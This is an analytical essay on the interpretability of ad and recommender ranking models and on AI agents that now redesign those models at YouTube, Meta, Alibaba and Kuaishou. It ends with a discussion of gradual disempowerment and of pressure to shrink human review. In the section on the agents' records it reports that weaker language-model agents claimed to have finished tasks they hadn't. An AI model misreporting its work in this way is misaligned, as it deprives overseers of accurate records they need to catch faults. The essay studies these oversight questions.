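Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 for using readable models in high-stakes decisions instead of relying on explanations of black boxes. As Kaur and colleagues summarise her objection, such an explanation may not faithfully represent what the model does. An explanation that is simpler than the model has to leave something out, and the engineer can't tell from the explanation alone whether the missing part matters. An additive model avoids this problem because the curves an engineer reads are the same ones the model uses to make predictions.

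The usual reply is that large companies can't accept the loss of accuracy. Google's ad engineers consider a gain of 0.1% significant, so a loss of several per cent would be very hard to justify. Scale is also a problem. Engineers can study 136 curves, but not a separate value for each of a billion ads, and they couldn't interpret a curve for one number in an embedding.

I think the reply succeeds for the largest ad models, but it's too quick as a general rule.

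On the income data that Kaur and colleagues used, the additive model was right 90.7% of the time and the boosted trees 90.4%, so the more readable model was no less accurate. A company has to measure a loss of accuracy before it can cite that loss as a reason for using a less readable model. Rudin's argument concerns high-stakes decisions, and people disagree about which rankings are high-stakes. Zhuang and colleagues include ad targeting, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim thought ad servers needed no explanation.

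Readable models don't make people notice faults, either. In the survey, people read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data or the model.

### Looking inside recommenders

Tools that alter a model's inputs reveal little about its embeddings. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) argues that feature attribution can explain a prediction but typically doesn't explain what the embedding space means. Researchers have therefore borrowed sparse autoencoders from work on language models.

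A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few directions, chosen from a long list. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which applies the method to recommenders that favour popular items, gives the two steps:

a = the K largest values of max(0, Wₑ(x − b)), with the rest set to 0

x̂ = W_d a + b

The first step turns the embedding x into a long list a that is mostly zeros. The second step uses that list to compute x̂, an approximation of x, and training reduces the difference between the two.

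In the earlier advertising example, a user's row was (0.9, −0.2), and the 0.9 had no meaning on its own. Suppose an autoencoder has learned the direction (1.0, −0.2), which is active mainly for people who look at bicycles. It can rewrite the user's row as 0.9 times that direction alone, which gives (0.90, −0.18). An engineer can then read the 0.9 as an interest in cycling, but that label is a guess based on examples, and the rebuilt row differs slightly from the original.

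The guess is more convincing if changing the direction has the expected effect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) reports that changing directions in recommenders had effects that consistently matched the directions' labels. This would give ranking teams a new kind of repair: turning down one learned feature without retraining the model. But an autoencoder describes only the layer it was trained on, and Meta's ad predictions pass through many layers and sometimes several models.

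Some researchers who study language models now judge their methods by practical results. Neel Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the interpretability team he leads has turned to tasks it can test on today's models. Anthropic trained its model Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, and reports that the text makes unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect.

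Translating a model's internal activity into text may suit rankers built on language models, such as Google's DeepRank, better than ad models that learn from IDs and clicks, because language models already connect that activity with words. An ad model may never have processed a sentence. Google's eDeepRank is also meant to make ranking easier to understand, by splitting a score into more readable parts.

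### What the tools restore, test by test

Explanation tools are most useful for explaining a single result. Shapley values can reduce the 2,400 small differences in Yahoo's boosted trees to one number per signal, which an engineer can read. These numbers are useful if the signals mean something and the engineer knows the baseline, but they help much less when the inputs are embeddings.

Running an altered input through the model is a safer way to predict the effect of the change than reading a Shapley value. The prediction holds only until engineers retrain the model, and they still need an A/B test to learn how users will react.

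Explanation tools can speed up repairs by pointing to a suspicious signal, as the heatmaps did for the cheek detector. But people overlook much of what the charts show, and the tools are poor at finding the training examples that caused a fault. Steering with sparse autoencoders could eventually let engineers make some repairs more directly.

The tools help least with predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, because they describe only the cases they are given. In an experiment with image classifiers, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that uninformative explanations even made people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions. For unfamiliar inputs, additive models are the exception. Zhuang and colleagues simplified the models' curves into a few straight segments that become flat at both ends, so an engineer can see in advance what 2,000 links would add, even if no page in the training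 data had that many.

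## What changes when AI agents design the ranking model

Even when engineers could no longer read a ranking model, they had still chosen its objective, architecture and training data, and they usually knew why. During 2026, Google, Meta, Alibaba and Kuaishou have all described AI agents that do part of this work. These agents are language models that run in a loop. Each one proposes a change, tests it and uses the result to choose what to try next.

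### YouTube's two agents

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents running on Google's Gemini models improve the ranker for YouTube's watch page. The ranker learns to predict a reward, a number that Google calculates from what users do in a session. Google's actual goal is long-term satisfaction, which it can measure only slowly, in live experiments. The agents therefore search for training recipes that do well on quick offline measures, then test the best ones on users.

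An offline agent starts the cycle. It runs every five minutes, every day, to propose changes, schedule training runs and score the results. Each proposal contains the lines of code to change and a brief explanation of why the change might help. A typical proposal alters about ten lines in a model definition of about a thousand.

The offline agent works in one of three roles, called personas, each with its own instructions and tools. The optimiser persona changes the rule that adjusts the weights during training, and the architecture persona redesigns the network. Both judge their proposals by the model's prediction error.

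The reward persona can't do that, because changing the reward changes what counts as an error. A model that only has to predict clicks makes smaller errors than one that also has to predict satisfaction, because its task is easier. This persona first searches the user logs for patterns, such as whether people watch longer when they share a video. It then writes a new reward, trains a model on it, and checks how well the predictions match behaviour that Google values, such as long watches.

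An online agent decides once a day which candidates to test on real traffic. It ranks them by their offline scores and any live results, trains the top few, starts their experiments, and ends the experiments of candidates that have dropped in the ranking. Both agents work from the Experiment Journal, a shared record of past configurations and their scores. When the researchers compared seven versions of the optimiser persona, the one without this history performed worst.

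Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the live results at the end. The prompts list the main metrics in order of importance and set limits on side effects, so people still decide what counts as an improvement.

### What YouTube launched

These are the agents' main launches on the watch page:

| Change | Effect across YouTube | Effect on the page |
|---|---|---|
| New optimiser | +0.06% | +0.12% |
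| Gated network | +0.06% | +0.14% |
| Refined gate | −0.02%, not significant | +0.12% |
| New reward formula | +0.05% | +0.17% |
| New constants in the reward | +0.05% | +0.21% |

Other changes made training eight times faster. The gains in the metrics were small, which is normal for such a mature system. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the previous six months' manual launches on the YouTube-wide metric and 73% on the page's own metric. Engineers had spent several months trying to find reward constants that improved both metrics, and the agent found some in two weeks.

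The agents run about 100 experiments a week, while engineers ran between one and ten. The larger number makes it harder for the final reviewer to tell real improvements from chance results. If 100 useless changes each had a live test at the usual 95% confidence level, two or three would look like improvements. The reviewer therefore needs to know how many candidates failed as well as which ones succeeded.

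### Readable code, uncertain reasons

The agents write code that engineers can read. YouTube's old reward had the form (A + B) × C, and the agent multiplied it by a new factor, N, which reflects whether the user is actively engaging with the site. Google hasn't published the details, but the outline would fit a formula like this one:

N = max(0.2, 1 − idle minutes / 10)

After four idle minutes, the multiplier N is 0.6, so behaviour that used to earn a reward of 5 now earns 3. An engineer can see at once that N never cuts the reward by more than 80%, but still has to run the retrained ranker to find out which videos it will rank higher.

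The explanation attached to a change may also be wrong when the change works. For example, the gated network replaced a design that passed its inputs through two layers of 128 numbers and normalised the result. The new design keeps the first layer, then multiplies two sets of 32 numbers, one of which acts as a gate that controls how much of the other gets through. The agent added the gate, narrowed the second layer and dropped the normalisation in the same launch, so the A/B test measured their combined effect. If the written explanation credits the gate, an engineer can check it by training the six other combinations of old and new parts, but the launch process doesn't require this.

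### Mostly familiar techniques

Agents seem to rely on standard tools, such as gates and optimisers, most of the time. In *AutoRSE*, Tian, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave agents six published recommendation models, including Meta's HSTU, and 12 hours on one graphics chip to improve each of them. The agents had no internet access and couldn't see the test answers. The researchers paired three language models with three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its loop. Two of the nine pairings were incompatible, leaving seven.

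The mean gain was 16.1%, and the agents beat the starting model in 35 of 42 cases. They gained 29.2% on generative recommenders, whose published settings left plenty of room for tuning, but only 3.1% on click prediction, where the starting models were already close to the limit. On a model that handles both search and recommendation, five of the seven combinations did worse than the starting model, partly because improving one task tended to harm the other.

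Tian and colleagues then sorted 4,425 of the agents' experiments by what they changed:

| Change | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Averaging several models | 59.0% |
| Tuning existing settings | 26.2% |
| Training procedure | 6.6% |
| Input features | 4.2% |
| Architecture | 3.1% |
| Objective | 1.0% |

Of the agents' attempts, 91.7% were engineering refinements and 8.3% tried a new algorithm, though these shares are approximate because a language model did the sorting. When the researchers gave one of the agents a library of ideas from papers and competition winners, its scores were on average 13.35% higher than when it came up with its own. The agents could apparently implement good ideas but rarely thought of them, though newer language models may do better than those tested.

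This is fairly reassuring for engineers, who are unlikely to meet a technique they have never heard of. But the method agents use most often is averaging models, which is also one of the surest ways to make a single result hard to explain, as Microsoft's winning entry in the Yahoo contest showed. An agent scored only on accuracy gains nothing by keeping the model simple.

### The case for the agents' records

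Engineers who tuned ranking systems by hand often left without recording the reasons for their choices. Agents have to keep written notes, because little carries over from one run of a language model to the next unless the software stores it.

*EvoRec* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, takes this furthest, aiming for "human-free operation" of the whole search for a better model. A research agent reads papers and past results and proposes a change. A code agent implements it and starts the training run. Every five rounds, a third agent turns recent experience into general rules, called skills. An orchestrator coordinates the three agents. The system's memory stores each round's hypothesis, code, training log, scores and verdict, including failed rounds.

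Each skill cites the experiments that support it. One skill is to train on harder negative examples (items the user didn't choose) when progress stalls, and it cites rounds 14, 18 and 22. An engineer who doubts the rule can look up those rounds. The agents followed it in round 27 and got their largest gain, 2.31%. In a seven-day A/B test on a shopping platform in South-East Asia, the resulting model raised advertising revenue by 1.85%.

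*Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the agent's proposals passed review at Meta much more often than earlier ones, and that reviewers praised their statistics and their clearer accounts of what had failed. The agent helped most with models that senior engineers rarely looked at, which may otherwise have no notes.

### The case against them

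An agent's written reasons for a change still need to be tested. In *EvoRec*, the research agent has to state the gain it expects from each change, so Alibaba could check whether it predicts the effects of its changes by comparing its forecasts with the results. Mu and colleagues don't report this comparison. Some forecasts were wrong, though, because they list a focal loss (a different way of counting errors) that lowered the main score by 0.82% and a pruned network that lowered it by 0.87%.

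Some records may be false, since Gao and colleagues found that weaker language models reported finishing tasks they hadn't. Their agent also sometimes promoted a candidate after a single training run, even though results varied too much between runs to justify it. Meta added automatic repeat runs, which reduced the problem, and a person checks the work at the end of each stage.

Even an accurate record is useful only if people understand it. *MLE Agents* (Raj, 2026) describes a campaign on large search rankers in which agents completed 1,097 experiments and accepted 325 changes, including architectural changes that the team had never tried. An engineer who spent 20 minutes on each accepted change would need 108 hours, nearly three working weeks, without considering how the changes interact. The engineers kept control of the objective and the direction of the search, and reviewed the final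 model.

Engineers who ran their own experiments also learned from the failures, and that knowledge is probably the greater loss. An engineer who has seen ten ideas about freshness fail has some sense of how the next one will do. Wang and colleagues report metrics, costs and speed, but not whether engineers who now only review results can still predict the effect of a change or trace a fault as well as before.

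The record should at first help engineers repair a fault, because they can search it for the change that caused it. But if the offline data contain no page like the official notice in the puncture example, no number of experiments on those data will help engineers predict how a model will treat such a page.

### Fewer engineers for each model at Meta

The human share of the work can shrink quickly, as it has with Meta's ad models. Meta (2026) introduced its Ranking Engineer Agent in March. The agent draws up a plan and estimates how much computing it will need, and an engineer approves both. It then starts training runs, shuts down while they proceed, and restarts to read the results. It handles routine failures on its own. People make what Meta calls strategic decisions and give final approval.

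Meta says the agent "doubled average model accuracy" over baseline approaches on six models. It doesn't define the measure, and a mature ad model is unlikely to become twice as accurate, so the figure probably refers to the size of the improvements. Meta's staffing figures are clearer. Three engineers proposed improvements for eight models, which used to take two engineers per model, or 16 in all. In November Meta reported that engineers with agents could handle three times as many model adaptations, according to EconoTimes' *Meta says AI agents cut training costs for some ad models*.

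Another Meta agent, CORAL, changes the settings of live recommenders every three days (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, *CORAL*, 2026). It decides, for example, how many videos each retrieval source may contribute, and gives a reason and a confidence level for each change. An ordinary program then makes sure the total stays within budget. In its second cycle the agent overcorrected and the gains disappeared. After several more cycles it raised viewing sessions by 0.16%. The agent consults only its last three cycles, or nine days, so it could repeat a mistake from the month before.

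### A narrower job at Kuaishou

Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping platform, gave its agents much less freedom. In *SR-Agent*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) let agents adjust only the rules that run after the learned ranker, such as limits on similar products. They limited the agents to these rules because people can audit them.

One agent looks at a page of recommendations as a shopper would. In one case it noticed three nearly identical handheld massagers in positions 7, 12 and 13, which the rule against repetition had missed because the catalogue listed them under three different categories. A second agent works out which rule failed and why. The system is then allowed to propose only four kinds of repair, such as merging categories or moving a similarity threshold by up to 0.15, and it can't write code for the live service.

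Each repair must fix the original cases, do no harm in a replay of past traffic, get approval from the staff responsible for the rules, and pass an A/B test. If a live metric crosses a limit, the system restores the old rule. In a month-long test, orders rose by 0.71%.

Kuaishou's engineers can explain and undo any such change, and the agents also help them find faults. Staff working alone found 36 bad cases out of 500. The agent flagged 142, and reviewers agreed with 95% of those flags. The reviewers may have agreed too readily once they knew the agent's objection, but the gap between 36 and 142 is large.

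Kuaishou limits each change to a threshold to 0.15, but seven updates in the same direction could still move it from 0 to 1 unless staff also limit the total. The ranker that chooses most of the page is also as opaque as before. Even so, Kuaishou enforces its limits with ordinary code that rejects anything outside them. YouTube puts its limits on side effects in a prompt, which a language model might not follow, so its engineers depend more on the final review.

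### From lost understanding to lost control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A government funded by oil has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by their taxes, and AI could make many institutions similarly independent of people.

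Competition would speed this up, because firms that insist on close human oversight would lose to firms that don't. Where an institution already rewards harmful results, AI would pursue those rewards more effectively. Kulveit and colleagues mention recommendation algorithms, which have already helped make content more addictive. Problems would then spread from the economy to politics and culture, and back again, until people could no longer change the outcome. This could happen even if each AI system followed its instructions exactly.

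An owner can arguably control a ranking system without understanding it. YouTube's agents can rewrite the reward, but Google chooses the metrics for judging the result, decides what to launch, and can restore last week's model. *AutoLR* (2026) similarly describes an agent that does everything from research to packaging a candidate, while engineers decide whether the candidate enters an A/B test or reaches all users. No agent in these cases took a decision away from the system's owner.

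This reply is strong for any single launch but weaker for a long series of them. YouTube's refined gate raised the page's own metric by 0.12%, while the estimate for YouTube as a whole was −0.02%, too small to distinguish from zero. If that estimate were right, 50 such launches would lower the site-wide metric by 1%, and no individual test would detect it. Google could catch the decline by keeping some users on an old version for a year. Reversing it would be harder, because later changes would have been tuned to work with the earlier ones. Kulveit and colleagues describe a larger version of this problem, in which every agent meets its local goal but the system as a whole still drifts.

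There are also early signs of pressure to reduce oversight. In one cycle at Kuaishou, the agents take about five hours and 20 minutes and the human reviewers take three working days, so shortening the review is the obvious way to save time. Azhar and colleagues expect automated guardrails to "progressively" replace human supervision of CORAL as confidence grows. Kuaishou has kept its reviewers so far, and a company may reasonably accept a three-day wait to avoid a bad launch.

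The reply is also about owners, while Kulveit and colleagues are worried about people in general. Google could keep complete control of YouTube while its engineers, video makers and viewers lost influence over it. These cases are evidence only about the engineers' influence, and they don't test the larger claims about states or about problems spreading between institutions.

A company that needs its engineers has to take their objections seriously. Reuters reported that Meta explored shrinking some teams by as much as 60% and giving agents much of the daily work, according to Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart* (2026). The plan ran into an employee revolt and disappointing productivity. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress, and Meta's experience shows that companies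 can't always adopt AI as fast as they hope. This is only partly comforting, because the employees had more leverage while the agents were falling short. If three engineers can eventually look after eight models throughout the company, a revolt by the other 13 will matter much less.
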